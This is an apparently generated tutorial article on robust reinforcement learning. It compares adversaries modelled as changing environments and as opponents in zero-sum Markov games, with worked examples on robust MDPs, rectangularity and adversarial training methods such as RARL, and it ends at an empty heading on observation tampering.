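# Modelling an adversary as a changing environment or as an opponent in a game: two approaches to robust reinforcement learning

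## What are the two ways to model an adversary?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It takes actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The standard theory assumes that the agent's surroundings follow fixed rules and include no one with a stake in the outcome. That assumption fails when someone interferes on purpose, as when a vandal puts stickers on road signs that a self-driving car must read, or a rival studies how an automated bidder behaves and bids accordingly. Robust reinforcement learning is the study of agents that still perform well when conditions differ from those they trained in, including because of deliberate interference.

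A designer who expects interference can model it as part of an environment that changes over time, or as the work of a second player in a game, with actions and aims of its own. Both models build on the same mathematics.

### One agent, no adversary

A Markov decision process (MDP) models one agent choosing actions in states. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $P(s'|s,a)$ that the next state is $s'$. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

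A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value $V^\pi(s)$ is the discounted reward that the agent can expect in total if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The best achievable value, $V^*$, satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

In words, a state is worth the best available sum of reward now and discounted value later.

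In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) works this out for a slippery corridor with a left, middle and right cell. A step succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent stays put. Entering the right cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The best policy is to walk right. For the middle cell, the equation becomes $V = 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 \times V$, so $V = 0.8/0.82$, or about 0.976. The left cell, one step further away, is worth about 0.857.

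If $P$ and $r$ are fixed, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution, and at least one optimal policy is deterministic. An adversary can make both statements false.

### Where the interference enters

*Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark with more than 60 tasks, disturbs agents through four channels: rewards, transitions (the environment's dynamics), observations and actions. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds the policy itself as a target, since an attacker with access to the agent's neural network could steal or rewrite its parameters. Such an attack is closer to ordinary computer intrusion and falls largely outside both models of the adversary.

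An attacker who interferes with rewards changes $r$, usually during training, when rewards shape what the agent learns. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks on Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth in each state. By altering the rewards, an attacker can lead the learner to adopt a policy the attacker has chosen. For problems small enough to list every state in a table, one such attack needs a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of states.

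An adversary that interferes with transitions changes $P$, for example by greasing the corridor floor. Interfering with actions has much the same effect, because if the agent chooses "right" and the motors execute "left", choosing "right" now has different consequences from the agent's perspective.

An observation attack changes what the agent sees but not the true state, for example by adding a little noise to the pixels of a camera image. The agent no longer knows for certain which state it is in, so its problem becomes a partially observable MDP. Memory is useful here, unlike in a plain MDP, because earlier observations can help the agent work out its true state. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that perturbations compound along the agent's path. Damage can therefore build up through any of the four channels, since one bad step affects the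 state in which the agent must make its next choice.

### The adversary as a player

In the game model, the adversary chooses its own actions $b$ according to a policy $\nu(b|s)$. The reward $r(s,a,b)$ and transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a,b)$ depend on both players' actions. If the adversary gains exactly what the agent loses, this is a zero-sum Markov game. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (2023) treats such games as the foundation of robust reinforcement learning.

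Two definitions do most of the work. A best response is the policy that earns most against a given, fixed policy of the other side. The minimax value is the most that the agent can guarantee itself on average whatever the adversary does:

$$V^*(s) = \max_\pi \min_\nu V^{\pi,\nu}(s)$$

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that with finitely many states and actions this value exists, and that a variant of the Bellman equation determines it. The only change is that the value of a small simultaneous-move game between the two players at each state replaces the maximum over a lone agent's actions. The payoffs in this game include the discounted value of future play. The agent may have to randomise to play it optimally.

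Garrido-Merchán gives an example of a game that alternates between two states regardless of what the players do. In state 0 they play matching pennies. Each picks one of two sides, and the agent wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 otherwise. In state 1 the agent's first action pays 0 or 3 and its second pays 2 or −1, depending on the adversary's choice. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the minimax value from state 0 is 4.74, and the agent can guarantee it by choosing between its two actions with a fair coin in both states.

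Against a fixed adversary that picks its first action a quarter of the time in both states, an agent that picks its own first action 80% of the time earns 6.71, well above the minimax value. The best response earns 13.29, but it is deterministic (second action in state 0, first action in state 1), and an adversary that learns this policy can hold the agent to −5.26. So a high score against one adversary doesn't show what the agent is guaranteed to earn against others.

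### Averaging the adversary away

The two models meet in one line of algebra. Suppose that the adversary follows a fixed rule $\nu(b|s)$. The agent does not need to treat it as a player at all, because it can average over the adversary's actions:

$$P_\nu(s'|s,a) = \sum_b \nu(b|s)\, P(s'|s,a,b), \qquad r_\nu(s,a) = \sum_b \nu(b|s)\, r(s,a,b)$$

The result is an ordinary MDP. Its optimal policy, as Garrido-Merchán shows, is exactly a best response to $\nu$.

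Take the corridor again, and let an adversary grease the floor before a step, which cuts the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.4. If the adversary does this half of the time, at random, the agent's steps succeed with probability 0.6, and the value of the middle cell falls from 0.976 to 0.938. An agent that cannot see the grease has no way to tell this corridor from one that just happens to be that slippery, and it loses nothing by its ignorance. (With observation attacks, the same averaging gives a partially observable MDP instead of a plain one.)

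If the adversary changes its rule to $\nu_1$, then $\nu_2$, then $\nu_3$, the agent faces a sequence of MDPs. This is the changing-environment model, or nonstationary MDP. Each MDP has its own Bellman equation with its own solution, so an agent that learns gradually is estimating a solution that keeps changing. The usual proof that Q-learning converges does not cover this case.

The designer rarely knows $\nu$, and one option is to average over a guess at it. In *Reinforcement Learning under Threats*, Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2018) add to the MDP a set of threat actions and a probability $p(b|s)$ that expresses the agent's beliefs about the adversary's next move. They prove that for fixed beliefs the averaged learning rule still has a single solution. That solution is the best policy against the adversary the agent expects, which may differ from the one it meets.

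An adversary with memory may follow a fixed rule and still behave differently from day to day, because the rule depends on what happened earlier. If the memory can take finitely many values and the agent can see them, adding the memory to the state restores an ordinary MDP. If the agent cannot see them, the problem is again partially observable. Whether an environment is "changing" therefore depends partly on what the designer counts as the state.

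### Does the adversary react?

The sequence of MDPs does not show why $\nu_2$ came after $\nu_1$. This does not matter if the adversary is oblivious, meaning that its behaviour does not depend on what the agent does. Such an adversary can be treated as choosing its whole sequence in advance, which is how *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) defines it. For problems with a single state, *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) states the condition formally: the loss in round $t$ may depend on the agent's action in that round, but not on its actions in rounds 1 to $t-1$. An oblivious adversary can still be hostile and change its behaviour every round.

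A reactive adversary chooses its behaviour based on the agent's past or present policy. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) calls such adversaries adaptive and describes each one with a response function. This function takes every policy the agent has used so far, including the current one, and returns the adversary's policy for the coming episode. If it returns the same policy in every episode, regardless of the agent's policies, the Markov game reduces to a single-agent MDP.

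The distinction matters most when judging an agent after the fact. Performance is usually measured by regret, the gap between the reward the agent received and the reward a benchmark, such as the best single policy, would have received. This comparison is straightforward against an oblivious adversary, because the benchmark would have faced the same sequence of MDPs. It is less so when the adversary is reactive, since a different policy would have led to a different sequence.

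### A game with two boxes

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of these ideas, the "friend or foe" environment. The agent enters one of three rooms, each with two boxes, one of which holds a reward. In one room a friend has tried to put the reward where the agent will look, in another a foe has tried to put it where the agent won't look, and in the third the placement is random. The friend and the foe both predict the agent's next choice from its past choices.

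A simpler version has no walking. In each of 1,000 rounds, a reward of 1 goes into one of the two boxes before the agent picks a box.

Suppose first that box 1 holds the reward 70% of the time. This is an MDP with a single state, and the best response is to choose box 1 every time, for an expected total of 700. Suppose instead that the odds reverse after round 500. An agent that sticks to either box now earns an average of 350 in one half and 150 in the other, for a total of 500. An agent that switches boxes right after round 500 averages 700. An agent that switches late loses an average of 0.4 for each round of delay, so one that takes 50 rounds to notice the change averages 680.

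An agent can also ignore the evidence and choose a box by tossing a fair coin each round. If the reward is in box 1 with probability $q$, the agent finds it with probability $\frac{1}{2}q + \frac{1}{2}(1-q)$, which equals one half for any $q$. The agent therefore earns 500 on average against any adversary, with a standard deviation of about 16. No policy can guarantee a higher average, because an adversary who also tosses a fair coin limits every agent to an average of 500, so 500 is the minimax value of the game.

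Finally, the adversary could put the reward in the box the agent has chosen less often so far. An agent that never changes its choice then wins at most the first round, but one that knows the rule can earn almost 1,000 by alternating between the boxes.

| How the adversary places the reward | Always box 1 | Fair coin | Agent that knows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1, 70% of the time | 700 | 500 | 700 |
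| The same, with the odds reversed after round 500 | 500 | 500 | 700 |
| In the box chosen less often so far | 1 at most | 500 | almost 1,000 |

The last entry depends on how the adversary breaks ties. If the adversary counts all past choices equally, alternating makes the totals equal before every second round. If it then breaks the tie with a coin toss, even a fully informed agent averages only 750. The figure of almost 1,000 holds if the agent knows how the adversary breaks ties. It also holds for the smoothed rule that Gallego and colleagues use, which gives older choices less weight, because an agent that alternates then meets no tie after the first round.

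The counting adversary is reactive, but its rule is fixed, so an agent that tracks its own choices can put the difference between the two counts into the state and solve the result as an MDP. An agent without that memory sees a reward that keeps moving away from it. In the full gridworld, the agents cannot see the foe's memory, and Leike and colleagues tested two learning algorithms that had no memory themselves. A2C learned a randomised policy and did almost as well as possible in all three rooms. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, takes random actions only to explore. In the foe's room it learned to walk into a wall until a random action sent it left or right. This worked reasonably well until the training schedule had reduced exploration to almost nothing.

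Gallego and colleagues ran a stateless version against a smoothing adversary, with a payoff of 50 for the right box and −50 for the wrong one, which gives a minimax value of 0. A plain Q-learner lost. An agent that estimated the adversary's habits from its recent moves averaged about 0. An agent that modelled the adversary as another learner had a positive payoff, even though the adversary did not learn the way the agent's model assumed.

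### What the designer has to assume

To use the changing-environment model, a designer has to assume something about the sequence of MDPs, for instance that it changes only so many times, that it changes only so fast, or that it would have been the same whatever the agent did. The designer doesn't need a theory of who is interfering or why. Without some such limit on the sequence, past rounds don't help the agent predict the next one. In the two-box game, looking for the switch at round 500 is worthwhile only because the new odds then last for another 500 rounds.

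The game model doesn't limit how often or how fast the adversary changes its behaviour, but the designer must list what the adversary can do, assume that its aim is the exact opposite of the agent's, and specify what it knows when it moves. A robust MDP, in which the designer specifies a set of possible transition probabilities and plans for the worst of them, requires similar assumptions. The fair coin guarantees 500 rewards only if the adversary hides the reward before the coin lands; an adversary who could see the coin first would leave the agent with nothing. If there is no adversary and one box simply holds the reward 70% of the time, an agent that keeps using the coin misses 200 of the 700 rewards it could have had.

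## When do the two models give the same policy?

In the two-box game, tossing a fair coin is the best worst-case plan whether the adversary fixes its odds once or moves the reward every round. A designer planning for the worst case in this game therefore doesn't need to choose between the two models. The same holds for a large class of problems, which the theory of robust MDPs can identify because designers using it must state what the adversary may choose, when it chooses and what it has seen by then.

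### Planning for a set of environments

In a robust MDP, the designer knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some set $\mathcal{P}$, and looks for the policy with the best worst case over that set:

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} V^{\pi,P}(s)$$

The set may contain every transition table that fits a limited amount of data, or everything an attacker could do to the floor of a corridor. To solve the problem, the designer adds a minimum to the Bellman equation:

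$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s') \Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of possible distributions over next states after action $a$ in state $s$. In the slippery corridor, suppose a step succeeds with probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The worst case is 0.4, so the equation for the middle cell becomes $V = 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.6 \times V$, and the cell's value falls from 0.976 to 0.870. The agent still walks right, so planning for the worst case lowers the value here without changing the policy.

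The equation has exactly one solution, for the same reason the ordinary Bellman equation does. If two guesses at $V$ differ by at most $d$, the right-hand sides they produce differ by at most $\gamma d$, because taking a maximum or minimum cannot widen the gap. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side therefore converges to the solution from any starting guess.

Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), who laid the foundations of this approach, could read the problem as a zero-sum game against nature because the minimum can be treated as a second player's move. The agent picks an action, nature sees it and picks a distribution from $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$, and chance draws the next state. Garrido-Merchán points out that the robust Bellman equation is the same as Shapley's equation for this game. The opponent is a device for computing a worst case, so nature need not be hostile, and the mathematics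 stays the same if a real attacker takes its place.

### What the adversary knows when it chooses

The robust Bellman equation minimises separately for each state and action. This is valid only if the separate choices always combine into an environment in $\mathcal{P}$, an assumption called rectangularity. Under the stronger form, state-action rectangularity, the adversary chooses the distribution for each state and action independently of all the others. Under the weaker form, state rectangularity, it chooses the distributions for all actions in a state together, independently of other states. In the game, the adversary moves after the agent's action under the stronger form and before it under the weaker one.

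*On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a business that orders stock every day while the adversary controls demand. Under state rectangularity, demand can depend on the stock in hand but not on today's order. Under state-action rectangularity, demand can be low whenever the order is large and high whenever the order is small, which is more pessimistic than most businesses need to be. State-action rectangularity is more natural for a self-driving car at an intersection, because turning left and going straight lead to different roads with separate uncertainties.

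Garrido-Merchán gives a numerical example in which robustness changes the policy. Action $a$ leads to an outcome worth 10 with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and otherwise to one worth 0. Action $b$ leads to the good outcome with a probability of exactly 0.7. An agent that uses the midpoint for $a$, 0.75, values $a$ at 7.5 and $b$ at 7.0, so it picks $a$. A robust agent uses the lowest probability for $a$, 0.6, which gives a value of 6.0, so it picks $b$.

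The order of moves doesn't matter in this example. The adversary can only influence $a$, and 0.6 is its best choice whatever the agent does. An agent that picks $a$ with probability $x$ gets $6x + 7(1-x)$ in the worst case, so it gains nothing by randomising.

Randomising helps when the choice that hurts one action improves another. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, uses a small MDP that can show this. From a starting state, the agent moves to a good state that pays 1 or a bad state that pays 0, and then returns to the start. Action 1 leads to the good state with probability $p$, and action 2 does so with probability $1-p$. If the agent picks action 1 with probability $x$, the value of the starting state is

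$$V = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\,\big[\,xp + (1-x)(1-p)\,\big]$$

When the agent knows $p$, the best $x$ is 0 or 1 (at $p = 0.5$, any $x$ is equally good). If an adversary instead picks $p$ anywhere from 0 to 1 before it sees the action, always playing action 1 gives a value of 0, because the adversary sets $p = 0$. Tossing a fair coin makes the bracket equal one half for every $p$, which gives a value of 2.37 with $\gamma = 0.9$. As in the two-box game, the coin doesn't help against an adversary that sees the action first.

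For state-rectangular sets, the Bellman equation therefore has to let the agent choose a mixture $\phi$ over its actions:

$$V(s) = \max_{\phi} \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s)} \sum_a \phi(a) \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

For any one $p$, the sum is linear in $\phi$, so some single action is at least as good as any mixture. This is why an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. But the minimum of several linear functions can be largest at a mixture. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that the optimal policy under state rectangularity must in general randomise.

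The simultaneous-move Markov games of the previous section are state-rectangular, because the adversary's policy $\nu(b|s)$ determines, separately for each state, the effects of all the agent's actions. The resulting uncertainty set is convex (it contains every weighted average of its members) because the adversary can randomise its moves. *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (Wang and Si, 2025) describes state-rectangular robust MDPs as a generalisation of zero-sum games that allows the set to be non-convex and the adversary to have less information than the agent.

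### Why changing its choice gains the adversary nothing

The adversary might choose one environment at the start and keep it, or choose again at every step. Under state-action rectangularity, the second adversary achieves no more than the first, even though it has more freedom. The argument for this compares the strongest adversary with the weakest.

Let $V^*$ be the solution of the robust Bellman equation. Let $\pi^*$ take the maximizing action in each state, and let $p^*$ be the minimizing distribution for each state and action.

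Suppose first that the agent follows $\pi^*$ against an adversary that can change its choice at every step and remember everything that has happened. Whatever the adversary picks in state $s$, the immediate reward plus the discounted expectation of $V^*$ at the next state is at least $V^*(s)$, because the equation for $V^*(s)$ uses the worst pick. The same holds at every later state. Chaining these inequalities over $T$ steps leaves a remainder that shrinks like $\gamma^T$, so the agent's expected discounted total reward is at least $V^*(s)$.

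Now suppose the adversary must choose one environment before the start and keep it, and that it chooses $p^*$ for every state and action. This step needs rectangularity, which ensures that no choice restricts any other, so all the $p^*$ together form a single environment in $\mathcal{P}$. The agent then faces an ordinary MDP, and $V^*$ solves its Bellman equation, so no policy can achieve a higher expected return than $V^*$.

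Memory doesn't help the agent in this fixed MDP either. Grand-Clément's proof considers an agent with any kind of memory that plays one step and then receives the value of the state it reaches. Its expected total cannot exceed the maximum in the Bellman equation, which is $V^*(s)$. Repeating the argument for two steps, three steps and so on gives the same bound for the whole future.

The weakest adversary can already limit the agent's value to $V^*$, and the strongest cannot push it any lower. So every adversary in between gives the same value, and the stationary, deterministic policy $\pi^*$ is optimal against all of them. A designer can therefore use the same policy whether they model the interference as a sequence of environments from $\mathcal{P}$ or as an opponent.

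Wang and colleagues prove a more general version, which requires only that swapping the maximum and minimum in the Bellman equation leaves its solution unchanged. This condition always holds under state-action rectangularity. Under state rectangularity, it holds if the set is convex and the agent may randomise, and $\pi^*$ is then still stationary but may be random. The theorem supplies a justification missing from many papers on robust reinforcement learning that assumed a fixed environment but cited Iyengar's result, which was mainly about an adversary that varies over time.

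The two models agree only about the worst case. In Garrido-Merchán's example, an agent that faces the same choice repeatedly will always take $b$. If the true probability for $a$ is 0.9, the agent gives up 2.0 each time and never learns this because it never tries $a$. Trying $a$ once would lose it 1.0 in the worst case, and the worst-case criterion doesn't count what the agent might learn from the trial in a better case.

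### A fixed choice that the agent can discover

If the set is state-rectangular but not convex, an adversary that commits to one choice can be weaker than one that keeps changing its choice. For example, consider a discounted version of the two-box game with one decision state and a discount factor of 0.9. At each step, either action 1 or action 2 gives a reward of 1, and the other gives 0. A reward of 1 at every step would be worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

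Suppose first that the rewarded action can change at every step. Flipping a fair coin is the best worst-case plan, as in the undiscounted game. It earns 0.5 per step on average, for a discounted return of $0.5 \times 10 = 5$.

Next, suppose that the adversary must choose the rewarded action once and keep it. The agent can try one action at random, learn from the result which action is rewarded, and take that action from then on. Its expected reward is 0.5 at the first step and 1 at every later step, so its value is $0.5 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.5$. The robust Bellman equation still gives 5, because it computes the worst case separately at each step, without using what the agent learned from the previous one.

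Finally, suppose the adversary can also fix a lottery that assigns each step's reward to one of the two actions at random. This makes the set convex. In the worst case the lottery is 50/50, so each action gives an average reward of 0.5, the agent has nothing to learn, and the value is again 5. An agent that kept testing both actions could still do well against a 70/30 lottery.

| Policy | Paying action fixed | Paying action can change every step | Fixed 50/50 lottery |
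|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Fair coin every step | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Try one at random, then keep the winner | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

The entries are worst-case values. The 0.5 in the last row comes from an adversary that moves the reward after the first step and leaves it there. By then the agent has settled on the action that no longer gives the reward. The policy that is best against a fixed adversary therefore does far worse than choosing actions by coin flip when the adversary can change.

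Memory matters here, though it doesn't in an ordinary MDP, because the stationary policy that matches a policy with memory depends on the environment. For ordinary MDPs, Grand-Clément counts how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps weighted less. The expected reward depends only on these counts, and for every policy with memory there is a stationary policy with the same counts. If action 1 is the rewarded one, the policy of keeping the winner has a discounted count of 9.5 for action 1 and 0.5 for action 2, which a stationary agent can match by picking action 1 95% of the time. If action 2 is the rewarded one, the stationary agent would have to pick action 2 95% of the time. It cannot do both, and it cannot choose the right one because it doesn't know which environment it is in.

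### The 36 cases

Wang and colleagues work out when the robust Bellman equation gives the right value. They classify the agent and the adversary by the information each can use to make choices. A stationary player can use only the current state, a time-dependent player can also use the time step, and a history-dependent player can use everything that has happened so far. This gives nine pairings of agent and adversary, which they examine under four sets of conditions. The equation holds in 31 of the 36 cases.

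| Conditions | Pairings where the equation holds | Pairings where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| State-action rectangular | 9 of 9 | None |
| State-rectangular and convex, agent may randomise | 9 of 9 | None |
| State-rectangular and not convex, agent may randomise | 7 of 9 | Stationary adversary against an agent with memory or a clock |
| State-rectangular, agent must be deterministic | 6 of 9 | Any adversary with less information than the agent |

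The six pairings in which the adversary has at least as much information as the agent hold under all four sets of conditions. In these pairings, the adversary can work out the agent's mixture of actions at every step and respond with the worst distribution, so the agent can get at most $V^*$. The agent can reach $V^*$, or get arbitrarily close to it, with a stationary policy taken from the equation.

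The two models also agree when the agent remembers the full history and the adversary tracks only the time, provided the agent may randomise. The adversary can't see the history, but it knows the agent's policy, so it can compute the probability of each action in a given state at a given time, averaged over all histories. That average is itself a mixture of actions, and the adversary responds to it as before.

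Wang and colleagues link the failures to the agent's ability to learn about the adversary through its own actions. Their example with a history-dependent agent is the game above with different payoffs. Every second step leads to a good state that pays 1 or a bad state that pays −1. The Bellman equation gives a value of 0, but sticking with the winning action is worth $\gamma^3/(1-\gamma^2)$, which is 3.84 at a discount factor of 0.9.

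An agent that remembers nothing but knows the time step can also learn which environment it is in, if the current state provides evidence. In a second example, the adversary fixes one of two environments. In the first environment, action 1 always leaves the agent in the decision state. In the second environment, action 1 always moves it to either a rewarding state or a worthless one, with equal probability. The agent plays action 1 at the first step. If it is still in the decision state at the second step, it must be in the first environment, so it switches to action 2, which has an even chance of reaching the rewarding state in that environment. This plan guarantees a value of at least 1.2, whereas the Bellman equation gives 1.

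Learning explains the failures for deterministic agents less well. In one of the examples, the agent passes through one of two harmless states, chosen at random, before the game begins. It remembers which one, then always plays action 1 if it was the first and action 2 if it was the second. It therefore averages 0 against any adversary whose choices depend only on the time, whereas the Bellman equation for deterministic policies gives $-\gamma^3/(1-\gamma^2)$, or −3.84. The agent does this without learning anything about its adversary, because remembering the random state lets it randomise its actions even though its policy is deterministic.

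Rules against choosing actions at random are common in practice. Wang and colleagues mention medical treatment, where choosing a patient's therapy at random is often neither legal nor ethical. Under such a rule, the designer cannot assume that a stationary policy is the best one available, even if the uncertainty set is convex.

The most powerful adversary is history-dependent, meaning that it has full memory. It leaves the agent nothing to exploit, so planning against it is comparatively simple, and a robust MDP with such an adversary always has a Bellman equation. Wang and colleagues suggest using it where the real environment is too complicated to model. Their example is an agent that learned to bid in second-price advertising auctions (where the winner pays the second-highest bid) and must now compete in first-price ones. Its rivals may adapt to its past bids, and modelling how they learn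 could be prohibitively complex.

### Exploring before exploiting

The Bellman policy can be too cautious against a stationary adversary with a non-convex set, so Wang and colleagues propose a history-dependent policy instead. The agent first acts at random until it reaches a chosen state, tries a chosen action there, and repeats this until it has sampled every action in every state. It then estimates the transition probabilities, solves the ordinary Bellman equation for those estimates, and follows the resulting policy from then on.

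The exploration lasts $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ steps out of an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$. That is 10 steps out of 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$, and 100 out of 10,000 when $\gamma = 0.9999$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the share of the horizon spent exploring goes to zero while the estimates keep improving, and the loss per step compared with the best possible policy also goes to zero.

The guarantee requires that, in every environment in the set, the agent can get from any state to any other within some number of steps $D$ on average, because an agent that can fall into a trap can't safely sample everything. It also requires a very long horizon. For a problem with two states, two actions and $D = 2$, the formula for the number of samples doesn't reach one per state and action until exploration lasts 1,024 steps, which corresponds to a horizon of more than a million steps. The theorem shows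 that the loss can vanish, but a designer with a shorter horizon would need a more efficient way to explore. And if the adversary can change its choice, the agent has the same problem as the agent that kept the winner.

If the designer cares about average reward per step instead of discounted reward, a finite period of exploration does not lower the average. Wang and Si study this case and assume, roughly, that neither side can make part of the state space permanently unreachable. A history-dependent agent facing a stationary adversary then does as well as if it had seen the adversary's choice before acting. In the two-action game, it averages 1 per step, compared with 0.5 for the best stationary policy. With discounting, the agent's return would be 10 if it saw the choice in advance but is 9.5 if it has to learn it, and the first guess accounts for the difference.

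Some of the earlier results are also weaker for average reward. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) shows that under state-action rectangularity, stationary and history-dependent adversaries are still equivalent and stationary deterministic policies still suffice. Under state rectangularity, an optimal policy may not exist, and any that does exist may need memory.

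### When the choices are tied together

Without rectangularity, a fixed adversary and a changing one can require different policies even if the agent learns nothing. For example, a cyclist wants to go to a town and back without knowing the wind's direction. Each leg takes one hour with the wind and two hours against it, so the round trip takes three hours if the wind stays the same, whichever way it blows. The round trip by train takes three and a half hours. In a rectangular model, the adversary chooses the wind separately for each leg, so the cyclist plans for a headwind both ways, expects four hours and takes the train. That is the right decision if the wind can turn at midday, but if it can't, cycling is half an hour faster.

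Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) make the same objection in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, using a pendulum whose mass and rod length are uncertain. Rectangularity allows the adversary to pick a new mass and length at every step, so the resulting policies are very conservative. They instead limit how far these parameters can move from one step to the next.

*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) drops rectangularity altogether and treats sets in which the choice for one state and action can restrict the choice for any other. Such a set would describe the steady wind exactly, but finding the worst case no longer splits into one small problem per state, and the robust Bellman equation does not in general give the right value. For the cyclist, it gives four hours when the true worst case is three.

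## How do game models train a robust policy?

Solving a Bellman equation state by state works only if the states fit in a table. A walking robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so its policy is usually a neural network that learns by trial and error in a simulator. To make such a policy robust, a designer can add the adversary to the simulator as a second network that learns to make the agent fail.

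### An opponent that pushes

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm of this kind, RARL, which treats an error in the simulator as an unexpected force. For instance, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect on the robot is something like an extra push against its feet. A policy that withstands well-chosen pushes should also cope with an unfamiliar floor or a heavier body.

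The agent and the adversary play a zero-sum Markov game in which both see the true state. They start with random policies, and training repeats two phases:

1. The adversary's policy stays fixed while the agent plays a batch of episodes against it. A standard learning algorithm then shifts the agent's policy towards the actions that earned more. The agent gets a set number of these updates.
2. The agent's policy stays fixed while the adversary gets its own updates, towards the actions that cost the agent more.

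Since a fixed opponent averages into the environment, any single-agent algorithm can do the updates.

The designer decides where the adversary can push and how hard. In Pinto and colleagues' simulated tasks, it pushed on the pole that a moving cart was balancing, on the foot of a one-legged hopper, on both feet of a two-legged walker, and on the torso and feet of a running "half-cheetah". The adversary learned to push a tilting pole further over. If the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up even more to keep the pole from falling.

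The limit on the adversary's force determines how pessimistic the training is. RARL is ordinary training when the limit is zero, but if the limit is very high, the agent never succeeds at the task and has little to learn from.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL, from different random starts, and compared them with policies trained by the same learning algorithm without an adversary. They then changed the torso's mass or the floor's friction. As conditions moved further from those in training, the ordinary policies' reward fell a lot and the RARL policies' reward fell less. When both mass and friction changed, RARL policies scored higher than the ordinary ones for most combinations on the hopper and half-cheetah tasks. With mass and friction unchanged, the best RARL policy scored 5,444 on half-cheetah against 5,093 for the best ordinary one, and 5,854 against 5,418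 on the walker. On the hopper and a swimming task it scored about 1% lower.

Engineers still use the method. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies the same alternating scheme to small uncrewed aircraft, using PPO, a newer learning algorithm. However, tests since 2017 have shown that training against a single adversary doesn't reliably make a policy more robust.

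### Tampering with actions

In RARL, the designer has to choose where forces act. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) proposes two models of an adversary that interferes with the agent's actions, and for these the designer has to choose only one number, $\alpha$, between 0 and 1.

In the probabilistic model, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability $\alpha$, like a sudden shove. If the agent follows $\pi$ and the adversary follows $\bar\pi$, the robot executes actions from the mixture

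$$\pi^{\text{mix}}(u|s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(u|s) + \alpha\,\bar\pi(u|s)$$

In the noisy model, the adversary's action $\bar a$ always blends into the agent's action $a$, like the constant drag of extra weight:

$$u = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar a$$

In both models, the agent looks for the policy with the best worst case.

Tessler and colleagues prove that the probabilistic model always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas the noisy model may require a random one. To see why, suppose that a task lasts one step, the action is a force $u$ between −1 and 1, and the reward is $u^2$, as when someone rocks a stuck car and can push either way. Let $\alpha$ be 0.1.

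In the probabilistic model, the agent pushes with force 1 and the adversary chooses 0, for an average reward of 0.9. Randomising the direction wouldn't help, because only one of the two actions takes effect and the adversary's best choice is 0 whatever the agent does. In the noisy model, if the agent always pushes with force 1, the adversary's best response is always to push with −1. The resulting force is 0.8, for a reward of 0.64. If the agent instead chooses 1 or −1 with equal probability, the adversary can't tell which direction to oppose, so its best choice is 0. The force is then ±0.9, for a reward of 0.81.

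The probabilistic model is a special case of a robust MDP, with a rectangular and convex set of environments that $\alpha$ defines implicitly. It also has a training procedure that provably converges. In each round, the agent computes its exact best response to the adversary's current policy. The adversary then looks one step ahead and moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the policy that is worst for the agent. Each round multiplies the largest error in the value by at most $1-\eta+\gamma\eta$, which is 0.95 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.5$. In the noisy model, the adversary's best move depends on what the agent does at the same moment, so each adversary update would require solving a small game in every state.

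In their experiments, Tessler and colleagues replaced the exact best response with a few updates of a neural network, which removes the guarantee. They also used deterministic policies for both models, so the agent couldn't learn the randomised policy that the noisy model can require. In most tasks, both models still beat ordinary training when the robot's mass changed and when nothing interfered. But on the pole-balancing task, the probabilistic model did worse than ordinary training, possibly because the adversary was too strong. The noisy model's results varied sharply with small changes in the training settings. Performance fell when the adversary got more updates for each agent update, although in theory it shouldn't matter in the probabilistic model which side optimises exactly.

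### Tampering with observations

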